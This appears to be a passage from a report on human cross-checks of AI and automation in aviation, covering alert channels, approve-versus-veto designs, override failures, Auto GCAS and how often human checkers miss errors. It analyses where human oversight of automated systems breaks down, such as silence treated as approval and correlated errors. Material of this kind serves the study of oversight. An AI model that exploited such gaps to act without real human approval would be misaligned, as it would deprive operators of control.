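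Pilots may also miss alarms for other reasons. In *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues (2015) mention that false alarms make pilots mistrustful and that the noise itself causes stress, which leads many pilots to silence an alarm before working out what it means. But they don't think these reasons explain all the missed alarms, and brain recordings from real flights support this view. In *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*, the brain's response to missed alarms differed from its response to detected ones within about a quarter of a second, which is very early for a deliberate decision to ignore a sound.

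Pilots may be more likely to notice the alarm if they have heard it before. Of the 11 pilots who missed it in the windshear, three had first heard it in the calm landing and eight had encountered the windshear first. If the two groups were equal in size, that is 3 of 14 against 8 of 14, a difference that could be due to chance. Even so, an applicant should be wary of testing a request on pilots who have just heard it several times in a briefing, because they may notice it more often than pilots in service.

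### Touch

Vibration is useful when the eyes and ears are busy. In an experiment by Sklar and Sarter, 21 flight instructors flew a simulator in which the automation sometimes changed its status without a command. A display signaled the change to a third of them, a vibration on the wrist to another third, and both to the rest. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), pilots with only the display noticed 83% of the changes, and the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. For one type of change, the vibration cut the response time from about five seconds to two.

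The display was the ordinary cockpit indication of the automation's status, which is easy to overlook. A large message in the pilot's line of sight would have been a tougher comparison. Pilots also sometimes missed a vibration while the arm wearing the device was busy. This is a serious weakness when a pilot is flying by hand, with one hand on the controls and the other often on the thrust levers.

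A vibration can carry only a little information. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes a device that vibrated on the inner or outer wrist to signal two different changes. Pilots misread 7 of 168 signals (4%). A vibration could therefore alert a pilot that a request is waiting, but a display or spoken message would have to give the airspeed and the gear limit.

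HF-04's guidance on choosing a channel is oddly worded and incomplete. Its examples, "visual when auditory channels are loaded or tactile when auditory channels are occupied", both concern busy hearing, probably by mistake. A designer could still read them as a progression, with text when the pilot is hearing a lot and vibration when the pilot can't listen at all. They leave out tasks that load the user's vision, for which EASA suggests sound under HF-20, an objective on acknowledging gestures. Neither passage separates getting the person's attention from giving them the information, although different senses may suit each.

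### The alerting rules for large aeroplanes

Aviation rules require some alerts to use more than one sense. EASA's CS 25.1322, *Flight Crew Alerting*, sorts alerts in large aeroplanes into three categories by how soon the crew must notice and respond. The FAA (2022) uses the same categories and requires alerts in the two most urgent to use at least two senses.

| Category | What the crew must do | Senses | Colour |
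|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice immediately and respond immediately | At least two | Red |
| Caution | Notice immediately and respond afterwards | At least two | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Notice, and possibly respond afterwards | Normally one | Any except red or green |

A typical warning combines a flashing light, a written message and a sound. For the most time-critical warnings, such as those for nearby terrain, the guidance recommends a unique voice message or tone and a unique visual message in each pilot's main field of view. Touch, in the form of a vibration, can count as one of the two senses.

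When several alerts occur at once, time-critical warnings come first, then other warnings, then cautions, then advisories. Each sound should normally finish before the next begins, but a more urgent alert must interrupt it if waiting would delay the crew's response. The system may then repeat the interrupted alert if its cause is still present.

Suppose a spoken gear request takes 6 seconds and begins 20 seconds before the pilot must decide. Without interruption, the pilot has 14 seconds left after hearing it. If an 8-second warning interrupts the request after 3 seconds and the system then repeats the request from the beginning, the pilot has only 3 seconds left. The aircraft's speed may also have changed by then. A designer could avoid the repetition by keeping the request on a display, or by having the system withdraw it and leave the gear where it is.

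A cross-check request may not belong in any of the three alert categories, because the guidance reserves alerts for non-normal conditions and events, and lowering the gear on an ordinary approach is neither. Other messages must not interfere with alerts, and the rule limits their use of red, amber and yellow. Making a routine request look like a caution to get the pilot's attention may make real cautions less effective. Air traffic control has less regulation to draw on. EASA acknowledges that the EU regulation on air traffic services does not require equipment designers to consider human factors.

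### Spoken exchanges

Speech lets a pilot ask for a reason without looking away from the approach, but it makes misunderstandings more likely. Objectives HF-10 to HF-14 in Issue 02 apply to systems that use natural spoken language.

Under HF-10, the system should process what the user says and acknowledge the user's intention. EASA also wants the user to be able to detect a wrong interpretation easily. A reply of "Gear down at six miles" shows the pilot what the system has understood, whereas "OK" only acknowledges the pilot.

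HF-11 and HF-12 cover mistakes by the user. A listener misunderstands when they miss the literal meaning, perhaps because the radio cut out, and misinterprets when they fill a gap in a way the speaker did not intend. The system should look for both in the user's replies and actions. For example, a pilot who says "yes" to a gear request and then reaches for the flap lever has probably misunderstood something.

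HF-13 requires the system to resolve a confirmed mistake. The system can repeat the message with more emphasis, ask a question, explain the context, speak louder or add a visual or tactile cue. EASA doesn't rank these options, but some are better than others. If the pilot missed the message because the controller was talking, repeating it more loudly makes both the system and the controller harder to hear, so showing it as text would be better.

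Under HF-14, the system should take turns and stay silent while the user is talking to someone else. It may interrupt with a higher-priority message, particularly if an emergency is going unaddressed. Taking turns also means staying silent for the few seconds after a pilot asks the controller a question, so that the controller can answer.

Waiting for a turn to speak also uses up available time. If a request has 20 seconds to spare and waits for a 15-second radio exchange, only 5 seconds remain. The designer needs to include this wait in the required time and set a limit after which the system displays the request as text instead. The system should not interrupt a controller just because it raised a request late.

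The system could also treat an answer meant for someone else as a reply to its own question. A pilot might say "affirm" to the controller just after the system has asked about the gear. Having the system repeat the decision back helps only if the pilot is listening, so a button may be a safer way to approve a critical action.

Speech recognition adds errors. *ASTRA* (2026) describes a training simulator for controllers in Singapore. Off-the-shelf software had word error rates of up to 107.80% on Singaporean-accented aviation speech. The rate can exceed 100% because words the software adds also count as errors. Training on local speech reduced the rate to 23.45%, or roughly one error for every four words. Some of these errors would not change the meaning, but one wrong digit in a heading would. EASA also describes spoken *procedural* language, which has a small vocabulary and fixed word order,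 like radio calls. These restrictions make errors easier to spot, but the user has to remember the permitted phrases.

### Trials of cockpit assistants

Professional pilots have recently tested AI assistants, not all of which spoke. In autumn 2025, 21 commercial pilots tested an assistant from the European project JARVIS in a simulator. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, the trial examined how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it, how it supports them in different phases of flight, and how it affects workload and situation awareness.

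In another trial, 24 US Air Force test pilot students flew a Learjet 25 with and without an AI assistant, FlightGlobal reported. By the time Stanford University (2026) described the work, the researchers had built a new version that talks to pilots, but they were still analysing the trial results. Comparing the two versions in the same scenarios would help show what speech adds.

Some of the most relevant measurements so far of conversation with an AI system come from cars. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, tested 32 drivers as they talked to Google's Gemini Live. The mental load was similar to that of a hands-free phone call, and the average glance away from the road was well under two seconds. Speech therefore demanded little of the drivers' eyes but still took up attention, which the pilots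 in the windshear landing seem to have lacked.

### Changing channel automatically

Under HF-04, the system itself should select the most appropriate way of communicating. The argument is that no single channel is always free. A system that shows text during radio calls and speaks when the pilot is looking outside could prevent many missed requests.

However, if the system uses whichever sense is free, the pilot doesn't know which sense the next request will use. Sarter cites research showing that people detect a cue faster and more often in the sense where they expect it, and less well in the others. The system also has to judge correctly which sense is free. To illustrate how much these problems matter with invented figures, suppose the pilot's hearing is busy 20% of the time. The pilot misses 40% of spoken requests while it is busy and 2% at other times, and misses 10% of text requests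 at any time.

| Design | Requests missed |
|---|---|
| Always voice | 9.6% |
| Always text | 10% |
| Switches, and always judges correctly | 3.6% |
| Switches, and judges correctly 80% of the time | 6.1% |
| The same, but unpredictability adds 5 percentage points | 11.1% |
| Voice and text together | 1.0% |

Switching between voice and text is better than always using either one, until the unpredictability cancels the benefit. Using both together looks best, but the 1.0% figure assumes that missing the voice doesn't make a pilot more likely to miss the text, which is doubtful if the pilot is overloaded. Adding voice to text also made the instructors in Helleberg and Wickens's experiment fly less accurately.

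Equipment can detect almost perfectly whether someone is transmitting on the radio, but it can only estimate whether a pilot has attention to spare. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a system that estimates this from blood oxygen changes in the brain, measured with infrared light, and adjusts its visual, spoken and text guidance accordingly. Eight licensed pilots tried it on a preflight task in virtual reality. The study compared it with random changes of feedback as well as a baseline, which is a good way to test whether the estimate is useful. But eight pilots are too few to settle that, and a preflight check on the ground has little of the time pressure of an approach.

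The system could follow a simple rule that is easier to defend: always show the request in the same place on the display and change only the cue that draws attention to it, using a vibration during radio calls and a short tone otherwise. Pilots could learn this in training, and it would fit the guidance on CS 25.1322, which calls for alerts to be presented consistently. If the system chose the wrong cue, a pilot who looked at the usual place would still find the request.

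## Approve, veto or override: how the operator intervenes

After a pilot or controller finds a request, the outcome depends partly on what the system does if they don't answer. The system can wait for approval, which researchers call management by consent. It can act after a set time unless the person vetoes the action, a form of management by exception. It can act first and let the person reverse the action, or act with no way for anyone to stop it.

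| Design | The person does nothing | The person refuses | The answer comes late | The link to the person fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for approval | Nothing happens | Nothing happens, and the person needs another plan | Approval may start an action that no longer fits the situation | Nothing happens |
| Acts unless vetoed | The action goes ahead | The system cancels the action, and the person needs another plan | The action has begun, so the veto has to work as a reversal | The action goes ahead unless the designer prevents it |
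| Acts, then allows reversal | The action stands | The person reverses it, if that is still possible | Reversal may be harder or impossible | The action stands, and the person cannot reverse it |
| Acts alone | The action stands | Refusal has no effect | The answer has no effect | An on-board system carries on |

A late approval can be dangerous. If a pilot approves a landing gear request 40 seconds after it appears, the aircraft may have accelerated past the gear's speed limit by then. The request should expire, or the system should check the speed again before it acts.

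With a veto design, a broken link can look like agreement, because the system receives no objection in either case. The system could pause its countdown whenever it can't confirm that its messages are getting through. That works for landing gear, but two converging aircraft keep getting closer during the pause.

### The en-route turn with a veto

In the en-route example, the system predicts a loss of separation in 120 seconds, and the steps after the controller's decision take 65 seconds. The instruction to turn must therefore go out within 55 seconds of the alert. Suppose the system sends it automatically at 55 seconds unless the controller vetoes it. A controller who needs 30 seconds to notice, understand and judge the proposal has 25 seconds to spare.

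A consent design gives the controller the same 55 seconds. If the controller has not answered by then, the aircraft turn under the veto design but keep converging under the consent design.

The controller has 25 spare seconds only if the pilot hears the first call, because a call sent at 55 seconds leaves no time to repeat it. Sending at 40 seconds allows one repeat but leaves the controller only 10 seconds to spare. Under the earlier assumptions about variation, the controller's 30 seconds has a standard deviation of about 10 seconds, so the chance of running out of time is easy to estimate.

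| System sends at | Average time to judge | Chance that the controller has not finished |
|---|---|---|
| 55 seconds | 30 seconds | 0.6% |
| 40 seconds | 30 seconds | 16% |
| 55 seconds | 50 seconds, with the 20-second explanation | 31% |
| 40 seconds | 50 seconds, with the 20-second explanation | 84% |

In the last row, the system nearly always sends a turn that nobody has finished checking. Calling this a cross-check would be misleading.

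The safer default depends on how often the system is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 95% of proposed turns are good, and the controller fails to answer 10% of proposals in time, whether they are good or bad. For every 1,000 proposals, a consent design holds back 95 good turns, and a veto design lets through 5 bad ones. The veto design does less harm unless a bad turn is at least 19 times as harmful as a withheld good one. If half of the predicted conflicts are false, only about half of the withheld turns would have mattered, and the break-even point falls to about 9.5.

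The same reasoning probably favours consent for the landing gear. If the gear stays up, the pilot can lower it a little later or break off the approach, but lowering it above the speed limit can damage it. The calculation also makes the veto design look better than it is, because people tend to need longer to judge a bad proposal than a good one, and may check a proposal less carefully if they can accept it by doing nothing.

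### What pilots approve without noticing

A consent design protects against bad proposals only if the person recognises them. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict, in which either the clearance contained incompatible goals or the automation was going to carry it out inappropriately.

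The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly when the problem lay in how the automation would carry out the clearance, and worst when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation doing more than a pilot expects. When a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight management computers delete all the altitude restrictions for the descent, because they may not suit the new runway. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to meet the restrictions, but pilots often don't notice the deletion. A request for approval should therefore show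 everything that will change, including changes the pilot didn't ask for.

Making approval quicker can also make it worse. Typing in an altitude takes a few seconds, but it makes the pilot read the number. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that loaded clearances into the cockpit automation without the pilot having to enter them. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they intervened late or looked for a fault in the autopilot.

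*Automation Management Strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred approving the automation's actions (management by consent) to having only a veto (management by exception), most often because approval kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards a veto when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was less critical. A veto seems reasonable for less critical tasks. High time pressure is a weaker reason to use one, because a hurried pilot who would miss a problem when asked for approval is unlikely to catch it in time to veto it.

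*Teammates Instead of Tools* compared consent and veto designs with two less automated ones in a task where people worked with drones to identify targets. Performance, stress and workload were all significantly better with consent and veto. Stress was slightly higher with a veto than with consent. One participant "did not like the drone making the choices for me" and would rather have confirmed each choice first.

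### A tower assistant that treats silence as approval

The European research project HAIKU is developing a digital assistant for remote towers, from which controllers manage an airport using cameras instead of a window. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, the assistant takes over repetitive tasks and may carry out certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. The controller monitors the traffic and steps in when something abnormal happens, such as an aircraft breaking off its landing or failing to leave the runway.

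In the tower case, a neural network called the Intelligent Sequence Assistant works out the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. The order appears as numbers on the controller's electronic flight strips. In one example, an arriving aircraft is flying faster than expected, which leaves too small a gap for a departure. The assistant moves the arrival ahead of the departure and marks the change with an arrow. The controller can ask for an explanation. If the controller does nothing, the assistant implements the change after a short time.

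The project places this assistant at EASA's Level 2A because it "gives advice", but the advice takes effect unless the controller objects before a countdown ends. The assistant is therefore making decisions that the controller can veto. A controller who is watching the runway could easily miss a changed number, so silence wouldn't necessarily mean agreement. The designers could start the countdown only when the controller acknowledges the change, or pause it during radio calls.

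A runway sequence is a good candidate for a veto design, because the controller can reverse a change until one of the aircraft is cleared to land or take off. After that, the assistant should need the controller's explicit approval to change the sequence.

The controller must also step in when something goes wrong, which may be harder than it sounds. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied an imagined system in which aircraft chose their own routes and controllers dealt only with exceptions. They gave four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher a scenario in which one aircraft lost its radio and altitude reporting just after starting a climb.

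The controllers first considered taking control of all incoming traffic, but thought this would be "a mad scramble". Having every crew announce its manoeuvres would have overloaded them. Controlling only the nearest aircraft would have left controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify it, but waiting for the evidence leaves little time to act. Their study was small and used static radar pictures with no time limit, so it is better evidence of how controllers reason than of how often they would fail. A veto design avoids part of the problem by giving the operator one proposal to judge by a fixed deadline. The remote-tower controller watching for a broken-off landing has no such deadline. Dekker and Woods recommend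 that automation continuously show how hard it is working to keep things on target, instead of sounding an alarm when it reaches a limit.

### Choices between yes and no

A controller who vetoes a turn still has to resolve the conflict. Changing the automation's plan can be harder than switching it off. Olson cites a study in which more than 75% of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control.

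*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a wider range of options. An intervention in this sense temporarily changes an automated process, and then the automation resumes. A driver whose car is parking itself might pause it while children pass, steer for a few seconds, or make it turn earlier to avoid the ground around a tree. A good intervention interface shows the relevant part of the process, suggests what the user can do, and makes each intervention quick to start, end and undo.

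For the en-route turn, the controller could have these options besides approval and refusal:

- Pause the countdown for 10 seconds.
- Change the turn from 30 degrees to 20.
- Require 8 miles between these two aircraft and ask for a new proposal.
- Take over both aircraft until the conflict is resolved.

The third option would suit controllers like those in the MAHALO simulations, who responded better to advice that kept their preferred margin. But all of these options take time, and the aircraft keep flying, so a 10-second pause uses up 10 of the 25 spare seconds. The display should therefore continuously show the latest time at which the controller can issue an instruction.

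Herrmann also requires that users clearly notice when the automation takes over again. On the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots received no message when MCAS restarted after they had interrupted it. Herrmann argues that if users have to intervene routinely, it would be better to replace or reconfigure the AI. An air traffic control provider could detect routine intervention by recording how often controllers veto each type of proposal. The chapter is conceptual and its examples come mainly from parking and industry, so a designer would still have to test these options with controllers.

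An override also has to work the way people expect. In April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300-600 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged the mode for breaking off a landing. The pilots pushed the nose down to continue the approach while the autopilot trimmed it up. Olson explains that on that version of the aircraft, pushing against the autopilot did not override it. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The crew could have disconnected the autopilot but didn't realize they needed to. Designers can reduce this risk by making a firm push on the controls override the autopilot.

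### When nobody can act in time

Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns because the acceleration drains blood from the brain. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, cite research that puts the total incapacitation time at 28 seconds. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning or a request for approval.

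The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) acts without approval. Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that it predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to pull up. If the pilot doesn't act, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 g and then hands back control. According to Aviation Today (2018), it takes over only after the pilot's last chance to react, on the reasoning that a conscious pilot who knew where the ground was would have acted by then.

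The system has three rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. It must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put them in danger.
2. Do not interfere. It must let the pilot fly low, use weapons and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

A collision avoidance system may put preventing collisions last among its priorities because pilots would not accept a system that often took the controls when they were flying low on purpose. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of the ground collision technology of the time, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them.

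In one case Shapiro describes, an instructor saw a student's F-16 fall from more than 3 miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds. He called "Two recover" three times, but the student was unconscious. The system pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 4 seconds before it would have hit the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli division said it had saved at least that many when she announced that Israel would install it on its own F-16s, NEWSru.co.il (2026) reported. The US Navy will also install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

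These rescues are strong evidence that the system works, but the totals don't include equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway or times the system took over needlessly. In testing, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those tests were representative, the true failure rate is probably below about 1 in 560.

Automatic action suits ground collision avoidance unusually well because the ground doesn't move, a climb is nearly always the right response, and the takeover is short. In busy airspace, an automatic turn away from one aircraft could send the plane towards another. The published descriptions of Auto GCAS also don't mention a trained model. Its record therefore supports letting a system make one simple, last-moment manoeuvre, but is little evidence on whether an AI model should send clearances.

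Airliner manufacturers have been slower to adopt the idea. In 2018, Aviation Today reported that a test pilot who had worked on the fighter system expected it to reach commercial jets before long, but that Boeing and Airbus had no plans for it in the near future. The engineer Don Bateman had already described to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) an automatic pull-up for airliners that would wait at least six to nine seconds after the "pull up" warning before acting. He thought pilots would be right to distrust the system as long as it needed an off switch, but he could not yet see how to design it without one.

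### Contradictory instructions over Überlingen

A person can also receive two contradictory instructions. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided at about 35,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, the collision avoidance system.

According to German accident investigators, 43 seconds before the collision a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the same crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. The controller didn't know about the TCAS instructions, and 29 seconds before the collision he repeated his instruction to descend, so both aircraft kept descending.

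The TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If one crew does the opposite of its instruction, the other can make things worse by following its own. The Tupolev's crew had about half a minute and no reliable way to tell which instruction was right. The controller was working two positions alone, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and part of the conflict alert system.

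The rules at the time did not say clearly enough whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. In 2003, the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures so that pilots follow TCAS even when it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who learns that a crew is responding to TCAS must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. The radar studies of TCAS compliance show that pilots still don't always follow it, but they no longer have to work out which instruction has priority.

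An AI-based system could become a third source of instructions. Suppose it is counting down to sending a turn instruction when TCAS tells one of the crews to climb. The restriction on controllers should presumably apply to the system too, so it would have to cancel the turn. TCAS instructions would need to reach the system automatically, since the controller may not hear of them in time.

### When the system questions a person's decision

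Under HF-05, the system proposes a better plan than the person's. This applies to work such as fitting fuel-saving descents into busy airspace around an airport. EASA wants the system to monitor what the controller does and predict the results. Since nobody is in immediate danger, the controller's plan should stand unless the controller accepts the alternative.

The system also has to act on a rejection, but EASA doesn't explain what that involves. At the least, the system should drop the proposal, base its next predictions on the controller's plan, and not repeat the proposal unless something has changed. If a controller rejects a shorter route because a pilot has just reported a storm there, a system with no data on the storm may propose the route again 10 seconds later. The controller needs a quick way to enter the reason, such as marking the area as closed. EASA's HF-06 similarly requires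 the system to act on arguments from the end user in abnormal situations.

HF-07 covers poor decisions in time-critical situations. EASA points out that one can judge a decision only by the information the person had and the goals they had to balance. A system with better data may therefore object to a reasonable decision, and it then helps most by supplying the missing fact. "Traffic climbing from below" immediately gives a controller a reason to change a turn, while "Reconsider turn" leaves the controller to search for the problem.

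The system also has to detect when time is short. EASA suggests using the phase of flight, how quickly the person is using the system, or signs of stress in their voice. None of these shows that a decision is poor, so the system still has to compare the decision's likely outcome with those of the alternatives.

A warning under HF-07 can easily come too late. Suppose the controller in the en-route example spends 30 seconds choosing a turn that would create a new conflict, and the system warns of it immediately. If the controller needs another 30 seconds to notice the warning, read it and decide, the corrected instruction goes out at 60 seconds, 5 seconds too late. If the warning takes 5 seconds to read instead of 15, the instruction goes out at 50 seconds. This works only if the system detects the turn before the radio call, for example because the controller enters the heading on a display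 first. If it has to wait until the call ends at 45 seconds, the correction goes out at 65 seconds at the earliest.

A sudden event such as a lightning strike can startle a pilot and disrupt their thinking for about 20 seconds. A cockpit assistant from HAIKU detects this from signs such as breathing and heart rate, compares where the pilot is looking with where they should be looking, and highlights the right instrument. The pilot stays in charge and can cancel the help. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* reports that the assistant helped airline pilots regain control quickly in two simulations, but gives no figures. Startle also matters for veto designs, because it would use up most of the 25 seconds in the en-route example.

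### Who should have the final say

Pilots' organisations want people to keep the final say. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) state in a joint position paper (ECA & IFALPA, 2025) that AI must support pilots and not replace them, with humans "retaining full control and accountability in all operations". The ECA went further in its comments on EASA's proposed AI rules, reported in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It wants human operators to remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warns against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical settings.

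This conflicts with EASA's Level 2B, under which the system makes some decisions without approval. It also seems to rule out veto designs, since a system that acts unless the operator objects has made the decision itself.

The best argument for the pilots' position is that the captain is legally responsible for the flight. Olson cites research from several fields showing that systems work poorly when the responsible person can't take all the necessary actions. Designers also can't foresee every situation in which a pilot might have good reason to overrule the automation.

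The argument for automatic action is strongest when waiting for a person would be fatal. An unconscious pilot can't exercise authority, and the student in the F-16 would have died if the system had needed his approval. His case is less relevant to airliners, which don't make turns hard enough to cause blackouts and normally have a second pilot who can take over. It would be more relevant to a single-pilot aircraft, like the one EASA imagines for its AI-based co-pilot, Proxima.

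As a compromise, regulators, airlines and pilots could agree in advance on a specific danger in which the system will act, and on a manoeuvre that a conscious pilot can override. Lockheed Martin notes that Auto GCAS has such an override. The European association's statement, read strictly, would still exclude this compromise, because the system judges when the danger has arisen. But the compromise would preserve much of what the association wants to protect, and it would not justify automatic action in cases like the en-route conflict, where the controller has 55 seconds and needs 30.

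A veto design leaves unclear who is accountable when the time to veto runs out. If the system sends a turn instruction because the controller did not veto it, and the turn causes a new conflict, the controller may be blamed for a proposal they never saw. To hold controllers responsible for such turns, an air traffic control provider would need evidence that the controller had seen the proposal and had enough time to stop it. A record of when the system displayed the proposal and sent the instruction would not be enough.

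## Whether the second check catches errors

A pilot or controller can have enough time, a clear request and a working veto, and still approve a bad decision. HF-04 assumes that a second party makes errors less likely. How much less likely depends on how often the person accepts an output that is wrong:

*chance that an AI error gets through = chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the person accepts a wrong output*

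| AI is wrong | Person accepts wrong outputs | Errors that get through, per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5 |
| 5% | 60% | 30 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 |
| 1% | 60% | 6 |

A more accurate AI doesn't necessarily make the combination of AI and human checker safer. If a manufacturer cuts the AI's error rate from 5% to 1%, and people then check so much less that they accept 60% of its errors instead of 10%, the rate of uncaught errors rises slightly, from 0.5% to 0.6%.

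The formula leaves out the correct outputs that a person refuses. Suppose the person who accepts only 10% of wrong outputs also refuses 5% of correct ones. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the check stops 45 wrong outputs and about 48 correct ones in every 1,000. That may be acceptable for the landing gear, where a needless refusal usually causes a short delay, but less so for a turn that separates two aircraft.

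Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. If a pilot's displays reveal 90% of the AI's errors, and the pilot recognises 80% of those and can stop 90% of the ones recognised, then the check catches about 65% of all errors. Even if the pilot recognised every error the displays revealed, this would rise only to 81%. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

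### Checks that fail together

The chance that the AI and the pilot both fail is the chance that the AI fails multiplied by the chance that the pilot fails given that the AI has. Suppose an airspeed sensor reads 20 knots low, so the AI proposes lowering the gear when the aircraft is too fast. If the pilot's display uses the same sensor, the speed looks safe and even a careful pilot approves.

As an invented example, suppose one in five AI errors comes from data that the pilot also relies on. The pilot accepts 95% of those errors and 10% of the rest, or 27% overall. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, 1.35% of decisions are errors that get through, compared with 0.5% if the pilot accepted only 10% of all errors. Adding a second, equally careful pilot with the same displays would reduce acceptance from 27% to 19%. An analyst who treated the two pilots as independent would calculate 7%.

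People can also share a mistaken belief. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) recounts the 2005 crash of a Helios Airways Boeing 737, which killed all 121 people on board. Someone, apparently a maintenance worker, had left the pressurisation system on its manual setting. The pilots missed this during their preflight procedures, the checklist before starting the engines and the checklist after takeoff. The same two people made all three checks, probably expecting the setting they normally found, so the checks were not independent. Three independent checks that each missed 10% of errors would together miss only one error in 1,000.

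The National Academies point out that people and AI systems have very different sensors and sources of information, and treat this as an obstacle to shared situation awareness. But the difference is useful for catching errors. A pilot may have heard the controller mention a slower aircraft ahead, while a system without access to the radio would not have that information. Giving the person and the system identical data would reduce the number of disagreements to resolve, but some of those disagreements would have exposed a mistake.

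Seeing the system's answer first also makes the person's judgment less independent. In the diversion experiment by Zhang and colleagues, most of the pilots who saw only recommendations accepted Hanover, probably for this reason. Haste is an unlikely explanation, because the airport closure created no time pressure and the groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to decide.

Time pressure may still matter elsewhere, as it did when people judged advice about uncrewed vehicles. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes earlier findings on time pressure as mixed, possibly because the effect depends on the task. Long runs of correct advice may also make people too ready to accept it. If an AI makes ten requests a shift and one in 1,000 is wrong, a controller sees a bad request about once in 100 shifts and has little reason to expect one on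 any given shift.

### How often pilots catch each other's mistakes

Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 ordinary flights at three airlines from the spare cockpit seat. He recorded every deviation from procedure he could see, however minor, and whether either pilot identified or corrected it. Dismukes and Berman counted 899 deviations, about 15 per flight. The crews corrected or discussed 18% of them.

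The average conceals very large differences:

| Type of deviation | Number seen | Number caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings on the panel that controls the autopilot | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| Coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Configuration of aircraft systems | 62 | 32 | 52% |
| Late or omitted callouts | 211 | 12 | 6% |
| Omitted verification | 113 | 1 | 1% |

Dismukes and Berman suggest that crews catch the deviations with obvious consequences. A wrong autopilot setting soon makes the aircraft do something unexpected, while a skipped verification usually has no visible effect. This is discouraging for cross-checks of AI-based systems, because a pilot who approves without looking is making the kind of deviation that almost nobody caught. The system can detect that the pilot pressed "approve", but not whether the pilot compared the speed with the limit.

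The 18% probably understates how well pilots catch dangerous errors. Pilots may notice a trivial lapse and let it pass, and in a sample of just over half the flights, 89% of deviations had no discernible consequence beyond slightly weaker safeguards. Other studies that Dismukes and Berman cite found that crews caught 36% of errors in airline safety audits and 63% in a simulator. The 18% comes from a single observer, so nobody could test how consistently he recorded what he saw. The crews he watched also had an enormous number of opportunities to deviate, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that they did so probably well under 1% of the time.

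Captains caught 27.9% of the other pilot's deviations when monitoring, compared with 12.1% for first officers. A first officer may stay silent about small mistakes because repeatedly pointing them out risks making the cockpit tense. This reason should be weaker when a person checks a machine such as Proxima, EASA's imaginary co-pilot, because there is no need to worry about offending it. But the person may stay silent for other reasons, such as believing that the machine has already done the checking.

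Accident statistics make cross-checks look weaker than they are, because an error that a crew catches seldom becomes an accident. Dismukes and Berman cite an NTSB study of major airline accidents attributed to crew error over 12 years. It found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84% of them, but that doesn't mean monitoring fails 84% of the time.

### When an automated aid comes first

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking (a commission error) or missing a problem because the machine did not report it (an omission error). *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments that measured both.

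In one experiment, 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker, they had to press the right button. Half had an automated aid that announced these events. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

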